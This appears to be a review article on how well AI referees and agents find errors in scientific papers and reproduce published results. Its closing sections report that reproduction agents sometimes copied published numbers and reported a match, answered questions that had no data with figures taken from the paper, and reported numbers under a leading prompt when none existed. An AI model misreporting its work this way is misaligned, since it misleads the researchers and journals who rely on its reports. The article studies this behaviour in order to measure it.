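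These systems often missed even blatant errors. The last row dips in the middle because the "subtle" general errors include typos, which models spot easily, while the "clear" ones include mentions of evidence that is not in the paper.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch because a referee has to know the cited work or look it up. Skepthical downloads the cited papers and compares them with the claims. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning it found 53.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found 57.8% without looking anything up. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is because the models have more knowledge of the machine learning literature. Machine learning also had more errors that general knowledge could expose, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper (14 of 45, against 4 of 45 in astrophysics).

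Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, covered more fields. They planted errors in 74 papers from eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics, and tested the most expensive models on 24 of them. The best system was OpenAIReview, which comes from a University of Chicago lab, not from OpenAI. Running on GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors. It caught 85.2% of the faults in experimental design or analysis, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the reasoning errors, but only 47.3% of the small changes to equations and numbers.

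That last figure is puzzling, because GPT-5.5 found between 74% and 91% of the mathematical errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode off, which may have made them worse at algebra. Some of the planted errors were also flawed. When the team checked 40 of them by hand, it judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The small numerical changes caused some of these problems.

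### How often they raise false alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues used the clean copies to count how many reported problems were false. GPT-4.1 first picked out the definite complaints in each review. Python code then checked complaints about numbers, and computer algebra checked those about mathematics. Language models judged the rest using the paper or the cited papers.

For every system in the main comparison except the two small open-weight models, less than 9% of the problems reported in astrophysics papers were false. In machine learning, the share was below 10% for six of nine systems. Skepthical, for example, reported 106 problems in the 15 clean astrophysics papers, of which about three were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, with rates among the stronger systems of 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

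These percentages measure precision, not the false alarm rate, and they are probably too favourable. Complaints that the judges found ambiguous did not count as false, and the judges often disagreed. The correlation between pairs of judges on the panel for general complaints was only 0.32 to 0.58. Nobody compared the judges' verdicts with a human expert's. The percentages are decent evidence that few complaints are demonstrably wrong, but they don't show that nine in ten are right.

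Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, where it used Claude Opus 4.6 to review 1,100 papers. Users voted on 690 of its comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason, classing 109 as false alarms (about 16% of all comments that received a vote) and another 49 as correct but trivial. The 16% can't be treated as an error rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and may have been more likely to vote when annoyed.

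Recall alone also favours referees that write a lot. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, or about 14 per 100 comments. Reviewer3 had the lowest recall of the systems tested, but it found 30 planted errors in 125 comments, or 24 per 100. An author with limited time might well prefer its shorter list. Litvak did not check the comments that did not identify planted errors, and these may have been right because the original papers had faults of their own.

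Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, looked for excessive harshness by having four models review 200 articles published in 2026 in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The share ranged from 17.5% to 100% across the models.

Hamroun takes this as a sign that the models object to sound papers. The evidence for that is indirect, because a model can ask for major revision without reporting an error, and articles in famous journals have real weaknesses that a second set of reviewers might want fixed. The spread between models is more informative, because they read the same 200 articles and most of the difference must therefore come from their own standards. An editor learns nothing from a referee that recommends major revision or rejection every time.

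### Why results range from 17% to 99%

Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each of the 200 articles. The weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report a much higher rate, 99%, on CRED, the benchmark they built to test whether AI checkers could handle their 1,000 AI-written economics papers.

Those papers came from a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation. Each estimates the effect of a policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a law. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a codebook that classifies the errors such a paper can contain. (CRED stands for Classification of Research Errors and Defects.) They then measured how many known errors different checkers found, and have so far tested 80 combinations of model and settings.

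The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% that July, about eighteen months after the first reasoning models. The lowest price at which a checker could find half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall is for papers with one planted error each. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and not every recent model has been tested on papers with two yet. An expert assessed the precision of Codex 5.5, an earlier leader, but the benchmark has no such assessment for the model with 99% recall.

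The checkers' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, about 90% of the reports a checker made with 90% confidence would be right, and people could concentrate on the doubtful cases. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the scores are still too unreliable for deciding when a paper needs no human review.

Several differences between the tests help to explain the gap between 17% and 99%.

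How many errors a referee finds depends partly on the model. The best evidence is from CRED, where recall rose from 30% to 99% on one benchmark as models improved. Models from the same period can differ almost as much. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Older results can therefore be misleading. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026) compared reviews of sound papers with reviews of altered versions and reached the conclusion in its title, but it first appeared in 2025, before the models that did best in the later tests.

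CRED measures how well a checker finds errors from a fixed list of types, while Hamroun asked for ordinary peer reviews, which also cover matters such as importance and style. A small change in the request can make a large difference to how many errors a referee finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning manuscripts and gave the manuscripts to two older open-weight models, which found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%.

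Zubeldia and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt more thoroughly. They compared a one-sentence prompt, a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error with examples, and a prompt of nearly 6,000 words that also explained how to look for them. In the astrophysics results below, each cell gives the share of planted errors found, then the share of complaints about clean copies that were false.

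| Model | One sentence | 471 words | Nearly 6,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5%; 8.7% | 68.9%; 17.1% | 61.3%; 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7%; 1.0% | 52.5%; 19.3% | 53.3%; 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9%; 7.0% | 20.9%; 27.3% | 37.3%; 5.6% |

Naming the types of error in the prompt helped every model but also led to many more false complaints, mostly about mathematics. The longest prompt brought false complaints back down, and its effect on recall varied by model. In machine learning, both longer prompts raised recall for all three models but made false complaints more common.

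**Tools and code.** Claude Code can check calculations by running programs, which a model without tools cannot do. With the longest prompt, it found 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 71.4% of the mathematical errors, while the same model without tools found 79.1% and 55.0%. But with only the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than the model alone. It could also have downloaded cited papers but never did, even with the longest prompt. A referee that can read the code behind a paper may catch faults that are not visible in the text, such as the twelve missing states in the childcare example.

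How a system reads a paper affects how many errors it finds. OpenAIReview reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims to catch later passages that conflict with earlier ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, this method raised GPT-5.5's recall from 59.8% to 71.6%. But in Alharbi's test, models found fewer errors and gave the paper higher scores when they could also see its figures.

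**The number of errors.** Litvak's papers had ten errors each, Zubeldia and colleagues' altered copies had four, and CRED's main test has one per paper. Recall on CRED fell when papers had more errors, so the higher error counts may have lowered the scores in the other two tests. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether a blatant error distracts a referee from the others in the same copy and found no clear sign that it does. They had no copies with a single error, so they could not measure how having several errors in a copy affects recall.

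Human reviewers have done worse than the better AI referees on planted errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30% of the major errors in the papers they reviewed. In another trial, described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. At a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). These studies used different papers and errors from the AI tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even Li, who doubts that AI reviews are better than human ones overall, agrees that AI is good at spotting errors.

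### How well planted errors stand in for real ones

Li objects that finding planted errors has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. Much of a reviewer's work there is deciding whether the experiments suit the question, which a planted-error test barely measures. This limits what the scores mean, but they still have some use because finding mistakes is also part of the job.

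A harder problem is whether planted errors resemble natural ones. Most planted errors change only one passage of a paper. In one astrophysics paper, Zubeldia and colleagues' model changed the number of dwarf galaxies in the abstract from 14 to 140 but left it as 14 in the main text and a table. A referee could find the error by comparing the abstract with the table, without knowing any astrophysics.

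Authors usually don't know when they have made a mistake, so they build on it. In the childcare case, the abstract, tables and conclusion would all give the same p-value of 0.02 because they came from the same faulty analysis. A referee looking for contradictions would find none. High recall on planted contradictions may therefore be weak evidence that a referee can catch natural errors that run through a whole paper.

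Awkward edits may also lead a referee to look twice at sentences it would otherwise have passed over. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model write 1,164 contradictions into 257 machine learning papers, then asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters thought 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

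The score also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak drew errors evenly from the different categories, but nobody knows how common each kind is in real psychology papers. If models miss the common kinds, a score of 71 is too high for ordinary papers. Litvak considers correcting for this by running the best referee on real papers and scaling up its counts. If it finds only 10% of a certain kind of error, each one it reports would count as ten. Litvak notes that this fails for errors that no referee finds, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero.

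The scoring also handles omissions poorly. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, a comment counts only if it quotes the altered passage and a language model agrees that it explains the error. If the error is a missing paragraph, there is nothing to quote. Zubeldia and colleagues removed some words, such as a qualification to a claim, but each edit had to replace one piece of text with another. Tests like these will tend to contain few of the errors that Litvak's systems had the most trouble with.

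#### Models that plant the errors and mark the answers

These tests use language models for much of the work because people are too slow and expensive. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the unsuitable ones, and Gemini 3 Flash then judged which of the remaining errors the referees had found. The referees were also language models, some from the same two developers.

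The marking seems fairly sound. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found no sign that any of them favoured referees from its own developer. One member of the team also marked every review of one paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with them in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the judges gave credit and the human marker did not, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the judges' marks and 31.1% by the human's.

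Teo and colleagues' judge, OpenAI's o3, erred the other way. It almost never credited a referee with finding an error in an unaltered paper, but it recognised only 86.8% of the correct detections. Mistakes of this size could reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores, but they can't explain a range from 17% to 99%.

The planting is more worrying, because a model asked to invent an error will produce one it can think of, and another model trained on similar text may find that error easy to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their errors may lean towards mistakes that language models notice, in which case the test overstates how well the referees would do on mistakes that matter to experts. They checked the planted errors by hand and found that most were real errors, but this doesn't show that they were typical.

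One remedy is to have people plant the errors. For the benchmark *SciReview*, experts in each field start from a research text written by an expert, add a few natural-looking conceptual errors and write the explanations that a referee's answer has to match. The rules exclude errors that a referee could catch just by looking something up. This avoids using a language model to plant the errors, but it takes a great deal of expert time and the errors are still deliberate. A test on natural errors needs real papers in which someone has already found the mistakes, and these mistakes will tend to be the ones that people are good at finding.

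## Searching the published literature for mistakes

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test on natural errors that uses 83 published papers. They contain 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or a retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no model's precision exceeded 6.1%. The precision figure is probably too low, because models get no credit for finding real errors that nobody had reported. Models have also improved a great deal since then, judging by the rise from 30% to 99% on CRED's planted errors.

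SPOT uses errors that people had already found, whereas in a literature scan an AI checker looks for unreported errors in published papers. One early effort, the Black Spatula Project, began after a paper with a simple arithmetic mistake led many people to throw out their black plastic kitchen utensils. By August 2026, AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases, according to Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026).

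### How a scan works

Most scans follow roughly these steps.

1. The researchers select the papers. A random sample can show how common errors are in a field. A scan of the most-cited papers, or of one person's work, can't.
2. A language model picks out claims that have a right or wrong answer, such as a formula, a total in a table or a description of a dataset.
3. The model compares each claim with the rest of the paper, with what it knows of the field and sometimes with the data. It flags the claims that look wrong and gives a reason. In the childcare paper, it might flag the statement that the analysis covers fifty states if a table listed only 38.
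4. A second model, or the same one with new instructions, tries to refute each flag. It drops the flags that fail and grades the rest by seriousness.
5. An expert decides which of the remaining flags are real. There are often too many to check, so the expert judges a sample.

Some scans look for only one kind of fault. Fortune (2026) reported that the company GPTZero found 50 invented citations that peer reviewers had missed in papers under review at ICLR, and then found more in papers that NeurIPS had accepted. Such flags are easy to confirm by checking whether the cited work exists. Other narrow scans use fixed rules instead of a language model. GRIM, for example, tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible.

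Unlike a planted-error test, a scan can't give recall, because nobody knows how many errors the papers really contain. Researchers can borrow a recall figure from a planted-error test and use it to estimate the true number:

real errors ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall

The estimate is only as good as the borrowed figure.

### Errors in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, scanned 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading machine learning venues: the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. They instructed the checker, built on GPT-5, to look only for objective mistakes and to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments. One model searched each paper, and another rechecked every flag and dropped those it judged false. The second model also marked some flags as potentially substantive, meaning that the mistake could change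 a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The process cost less than 50 cents per paper.

The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, and only 19 of the 2,500 papers had no flags. Just over half of the flags were about mathematics.

| Outlet | Flags per paper, earliest years | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially substantive flag, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
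| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Part of the rise at NeurIPS could have come from longer files, since the conference began requiring appendices to be in the same document as the paper. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS scan on the first ten pages of each paper, and the number of flags still rose over the years. But these counts include false alarms, and the team measured precision for all the years together. If newer papers produce more false alarms, for instance because they contain more notation for the checker to misread, the number of real errors has grown more slowly than the counts in the table.

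To measure precision, members of the team judged all 316 flags in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 (83.2%) as real mistakes and considered 86 of those (about 27% of all flags) substantive. GPT-5 was fairly good at telling which mistakes were substantive. It had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the human judges agreed on 62 of them.

The 83.2% figure may not hold for the whole scan. All 60 papers came from the minority in which the checker had flagged something potentially substantive, and the judges were the study's own authors, who had some stake in the checker doing well.

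Many confirmed mistakes were small, such as a robotics paper that gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others invalidated a result. A 2021 ICLR paper included a theorem that a method for turning networks into numerical summaries would never give two different networks the same summary if its component functions met certain conditions. GPT-5 found a gap in the proof, and the human judge then built a counterexample. It uses two networks, each made of two unconnected nodes, with values 0 and 2 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other. The method updates every value by a rule, and the theorem's conditions allow a rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The summary pools the values from before and after the update, so both networks yield the same collection, {0, 1, 2, 3}, which disproves the theorem.

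The false alarms had mundane causes. In one paper, the software that converted the PDF to text dropped a square root sign, and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula as wrong. Another paper used the letter Z for a quantity that most papers call something else, and the checker flagged this even though the paper defined Z clearly.

Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The formula then gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. If the checker catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the estimate doubles to 13. The scan is therefore good evidence that small mistakes are very common in these papers, but the number per paper remains uncertain.

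### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer published a list of 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in astrophysics papers. According to Handmer, the project indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. Handmer also noted that other researchers had cited the faulty papers many times and that most of the errors remained uncorrected. The best argument for such a scan is that an uncorrected error in a much-cited paper can spread into the work that builds on it.

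Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers Torrey knew. Durrett (2026) sets out Torrey's comments in *In defense of astrophysics* and concludes that many of the listed errors are Claude's own.

Durrett's first complaint is about the scale of the scan. It covered 50,269 papers, but for most of them Claude looked only for signs such as plagiarised text, leftover chatbot phrases and retractions, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, about 1.3% of the total. These were the 200 most cited papers and 459 others added in a later pass.

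The other complaint is that the entries are wrong. In the first, Claude disputed a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations match observations of how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy relates to its mass. It argued that the match depends on combining different calibrations, the formulas astronomers use to estimate the heavy elements from a galaxy's light. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it. But Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, a practice astronomers generally avoid because each one is known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the paper, having co-written one of the later studies cited against it in the list.

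This resembles the most common weakness that Kim and colleagues found in AI reviewers, which was ignorance of a field's norms. It also shows how a count of errors can include a disagreement over emphasis.

Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 entries, and chose familiar ones, so the reply doesn't show what share of the list is wrong. It is still enough evidence that nobody should quote the total as a number of errors. Specialists could roughly estimate the list's precision by judging a random sample of 50 entries, which would perhaps take a few days.

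### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, known for their research on inequality and wealth taxes. In October 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that covers 138 papers by one or both of them, many with other co-authors.

Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, audited every paper separately. Their instructions were to obtain the data, recompute the main numbers, and check that cited sources supported what the paper took from them. A third agent tried to refute each reported problem, looked for others that both auditors had missed, and graded what was left. The website lists 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper. It classes 147 as serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers have at least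 one of these. Among the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look stronger than it should.

An outsider can easily check some of these findings by comparing a paper with a study it cites. One working paper estimates how much Britain would raise from a tax that brings very rich households' annual tax payments up to 2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the paper assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, while the study it cites assumes 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. With the cited figures, the tax would raise about £8 billion a year instead of £10 billion.

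Other findings are about contested choices. Saez and Zucman assume that shareholders pay all of the corporate tax, whereas government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. According to the audit, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 8 to 10 points since 1950 under the agencies' method, rather than 13. That is useful to know, but taking one side isn't a mistake, because economists have long disagreed about who bears this tax.

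The 97% figure should also be read with caution, because the third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's main claim. A mistake that made the claim too weak would not undermine it, so the agent may have graded such mistakes as minor, in which case the figure excludes them.

The audit became famous when the economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on a widely read blog. In a post also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) described the audit as extensive and thorough and called for a "radical revaluation" of the work and of the policy arguments based on it.

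Zucman replied the next day. According to *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026), Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job and compared Cowen to people who cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Zucman added that the code and data behind the research were public and that other researchers had scrutinised it for years at conferences and in journals. The auditor had released neither code nor data.

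That difference was decisive for the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whose response Kelkar also describes. Pielke welcomes the fact that checking published research has become far easier, and expects a "replication revolution". But he thinks people who check others' work must let others check theirs, and that the anonymous auditor's failure to do so is reason enough to ignore the audit. Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, is gloomier and thinks nothing came of the affair. Kelkar thinks AI checking could help science where authors and checkers cooperate, but will produce endless papers and rebuttals where they are opponents.

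Zucman's appeal to years of scrutiny doesn't guarantee that a paper is free of errors, given how many the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed, and it doesn't answer particular findings such as the one about the British tax. Ignoring the whole audit, as Pielke suggests, also seems too strong when a reader can verify some of its findings without the auditor's code. But the audit's totals count the agents' objections, and nobody can estimate how many of those are real errors until someone independent judges a sample of the 2,035 problems.

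The totals also don't show that these papers are worse than other economists' papers, because the audit had no comparison group. Other scans of economics papers have produced very different rates. *The Economist* and the research-checking company Refine examined 100 papers, chosen at random from those that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026 (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). Several AI models, with a human reviewer looking over the serious errors, raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model rerun the published code of 4,452 articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 78% of the articles or their appendices. The figures of 10%, 69% and 78% aren't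 directly comparable, because they depend on what each scan looked for and how bad a problem had to be to count.

### Mathematics, where flags are quick to check

A much smaller scan went better. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in the author's own research areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Some were theorems that have counterexamples. Another was a faulty proof in a 2023 paper Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote. The co-author had noticed the fault a few months earlier, and the theorem still seems to be true.

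Five flags are too few to establish high precision, because a checker that was right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty tries. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. More importantly, if an AI system reports that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while verifying every proof in a paper might take weeks.

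A larger study relied on the same advantage. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes asking GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from mathematics preprints and search for explicit counterexamples. Among 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Another 30% had an error that was easy to fix.

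Major errors turned up in only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%), compared with the eight expected at the earlier rate. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which fits what colleagues report. But newer papers are also more likely to be partly AI-written, and a model may have more trouble finding faults in an AI-written argument, so part of the drop may come from errors the model missed.

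Economic theory also relies on proofs, but an experiment there gave a less hopeful result. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, whom *The Economist* cites in the passage Cowen quotes, found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace human judgement in finding the flaw, which is what a scan needs AI to do.

### How many flags are false, and who sorts them

Precision falls when errors are rare, so most of a scan's flags can be false. Suppose a scan covers 10,000 papers, of which 500 (5%) contain a serious error. If the checker flags 70% of the faulty papers and 10% of the 9,500 sound ones, it flags 350 faulty papers and 950 sound ones. Its precision is then 350 out of 1,300, or 27%.

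In general, if *p* is the share of papers with a serious error, *r* is recall and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows what happens when the error rate or the false alarm rate changes and recall stays at 70%.

| Papers with a serious error | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 350 | 950 | 27% |
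| 5% | 1% | 350 | 95 | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 1% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |

Reducing false alarms would help much more than improving recall. In the original example, a checker that caught all 500 faulty papers would still have a precision of only 34%. This is why most scans include a filter, even though it also discards some correct flags. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the false flags and one-tenth of the correct ones would leave 315 correct and 95 false flags, raising precision to 77%. The scan would then miss 185 faulty papers instead of 150.

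At the price Bianchi and colleagues paid, running the checker on all 10,000 papers would cost less than $5,000. Paying experts to determine which flags are real errors would cost far more. If an expert needs two hours for each flagged paper, checking 1,300 papers would take 2,600 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A 1% false alarm rate would reduce this to 445 papers and 890 hours, and the expert's time per real error would fall from more than seven hours to about two and a half.

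The people running a scan can do this sorting before they name any paper, as Castillo-Ramirez did with five flags. Bianchi and colleagues could sort only a sample of less than 3% of the flags their scan produced. They can also publish the whole list and leave the sorting to others. In astrophysics, Torrey did some of the sorting, and Durrett complains that the project ended up using human time to fix AI's errors. If Saez, Zucman and their co-authors spent an hour on each of the 2,035 problems, answering the audit would take about a year of full-time work for one person. People who publish unsorted flags do little of this work, so they have little reason to reduce false alarms.

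Castillo-Ramirez proposes that journals run an AI check on each submission and have referees examine any concrete objections. This would catch mistakes before publication, but already overloaded referees would have to sort the valid objections from the false ones. Castillo-Ramirez would also like every published paper to have a public record of the mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. This would at least spare each reader from sorting through the same reports again. The record would work better if everyone who reported a mistake had to supply a quick way to confirm it, such as a counterexample, a page in the cited source or code that others can run.

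## Agents that rerun or rebuild published results

Reproduction agents try to recompute a paper's numbers, which goes further than flagging suspicious ones. Many tests have used general-purpose coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. How often the agents succeed depends heavily on whether they get the original code, only the data, or neither.

### One reproduction, step by step

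Suppose a journal asks an agent to reproduce the 15-point estimate in the childcare paper, and the authors have shared a folder with their data and code. The agent has six things to do, and any of them can go wrong. Most of the examples below come from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), in which Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave agents such folders for 54 published papers.

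1. The agent reads the instructions and works out which script produces which table. One of the 54 folders held saved results but no script that could produce them.
2. It installs the software. Old scripts often crash with newer versions. Some call a function that pandas, a Python library for handling data, dropped in version 2. Others need Stata, a commercial statistics program that the agent may not have.
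3. It finds the data. Scripts often look for files in a place that existed only on the author's computer. An agent can correct the address, but it can't do anything about a file that the authors never shared.
4. It runs the analysis, or writes its own if there is no code. Writing new code means guessing whatever the paper leaves out. In one dataset that Kohler and colleagues used, the number 200 stood for Democrats. The paper didn't mention this, and Claude Code assumed the number was 100.
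5. It compares its result with the printed one. An exact match is too much to ask when an analysis has a random element. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the code of one paper on vaccine misinformation three times, and the same quantity came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. But a wide tolerance lets real discrepancies through. Kohler and colleagues used a scale, with an A for a result within 2% of the original, a B for one within 20%, and an E for one that was more than 60% off or had the wrong sign. Some of their largest discrepancies turned out to be a matter of units, such as cents in the data and dollars in the paper.
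6. It reports what it ran, what it changed and what it couldn't do. The worst failure happens here, when an agent that could not compute a number copies it from the paper and reports a match.

### With the data and the code

Alizadeh and colleagues turned their 54 folders into SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 questions. A typical question asks for a coefficient to three decimal places, or whether an effect is statistically significant. The team first ran all the code by hand three times and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They added ten questions for which the right answer was "No Data" because the folder lacked the necessary data. They also removed names, titles and result files from the folders and blocked web searches so that the agents could not look up the answers.

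Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, 62.1%. Claude Code got every question right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Much of the gap came from the second and third steps. Claude Code always got the code to run, while Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it could not get past a missing package or a wrong file address. Codex had a longer prompt for these results, with advice on such problems. With Claude Code's prompt, it scored 47.2%.

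Agents have improved quickly at this task. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark that also covers computer science and medicine, the best agent scored 19% in 2024. A later agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

The 93.4% figure applies to folders that people had already shown to work, so it is probably too high for ordinary ones. It is more useful as a measure of false alarms, because people had reproduced every answerable result in the benchmark and each wrong answer was therefore the agent's mistake. A journal that ran Claude Code on these papers and blamed the authors for every mismatch would have wrongly faulted 22% of them.

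False alarms matter most when few claims are wrong. Suppose 15% of claims fail, roughly the rate that Brodeur and colleagues found. Out of 1,000 claims, 850 are sound, and an agent with Claude Code's error rate would wrongly fault about 60 of them. Even if it caught all 150 bad claims, more than a quarter of the failures it reported would be false alarms. Someone would have to check each reported failure before accusing anybody.

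### When the agent can see the expected answer

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder. In a third version, they kept the paper and added a prompt, written in the voice of the project's lead researcher, asking the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to those in the paper.

| What the agent received | All 221 questions: Claude Code | Codex | The ten "No Data" questions: Claude Code | Codex |
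|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and the leading prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Having the paper helped the agents a little overall, especially Codex, which used it to work out how the files fitted together. But when a question had no answer, Claude Code always said so without the paper and did so less than two-thirds of the time with it. In the other cases it tended to take the number from the paper. This barely affected the overall score because only ten of the 221 questions had no answer.

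The effect of the leading prompt is less clear than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. They report that it lowered Claude Code's accuracy on the "No Data" questions from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. When Claude Code had the paper but no leading prompt, it gave 19 correct answers out of 30, slightly fewer than the 21 it gave under the leading prompt. Codex fell from 27 to 18 in the same comparison. Most of Claude Code's drop in accuracy therefore came from seeing the paper, while most of Codex's came from the prompt. These results are imprecise because there were only ten questions, each asked three times.

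The leading prompt also made Codex more persistent. It left 0.5% of questions unanswered, down from 12.2%, which explains its higher overall score. An agent pressed for a result will work harder to repair broken code and also be more likely to report a number when there is none to find.

In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the team blanked out the tables. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on the social science part of CORE-Bench, where titles and authors are visible, and both scored 100%. With the names removed, Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5%. Some of the perfect score must have come from something other than running the code, though Codex also left far more tasks unfinished without the names.

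#### Same estimates, different verdict

An agent can also report its results truthfully and draw the wrong conclusion from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested this by asking whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using one shared dataset. The human teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Claude Code, now running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the whole analysis 20 times, from choosing a method to writing a conclusion.

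Without steering, the agents mostly agreed with the human researchers. In all three groups, the most common result was no clear effect. Claude Code tried the most approaches, with 1,058 estimates to Codex's 359. When the team gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions did not change. In contrast, human researchers with such views had tended to produce estimates that supported those views.

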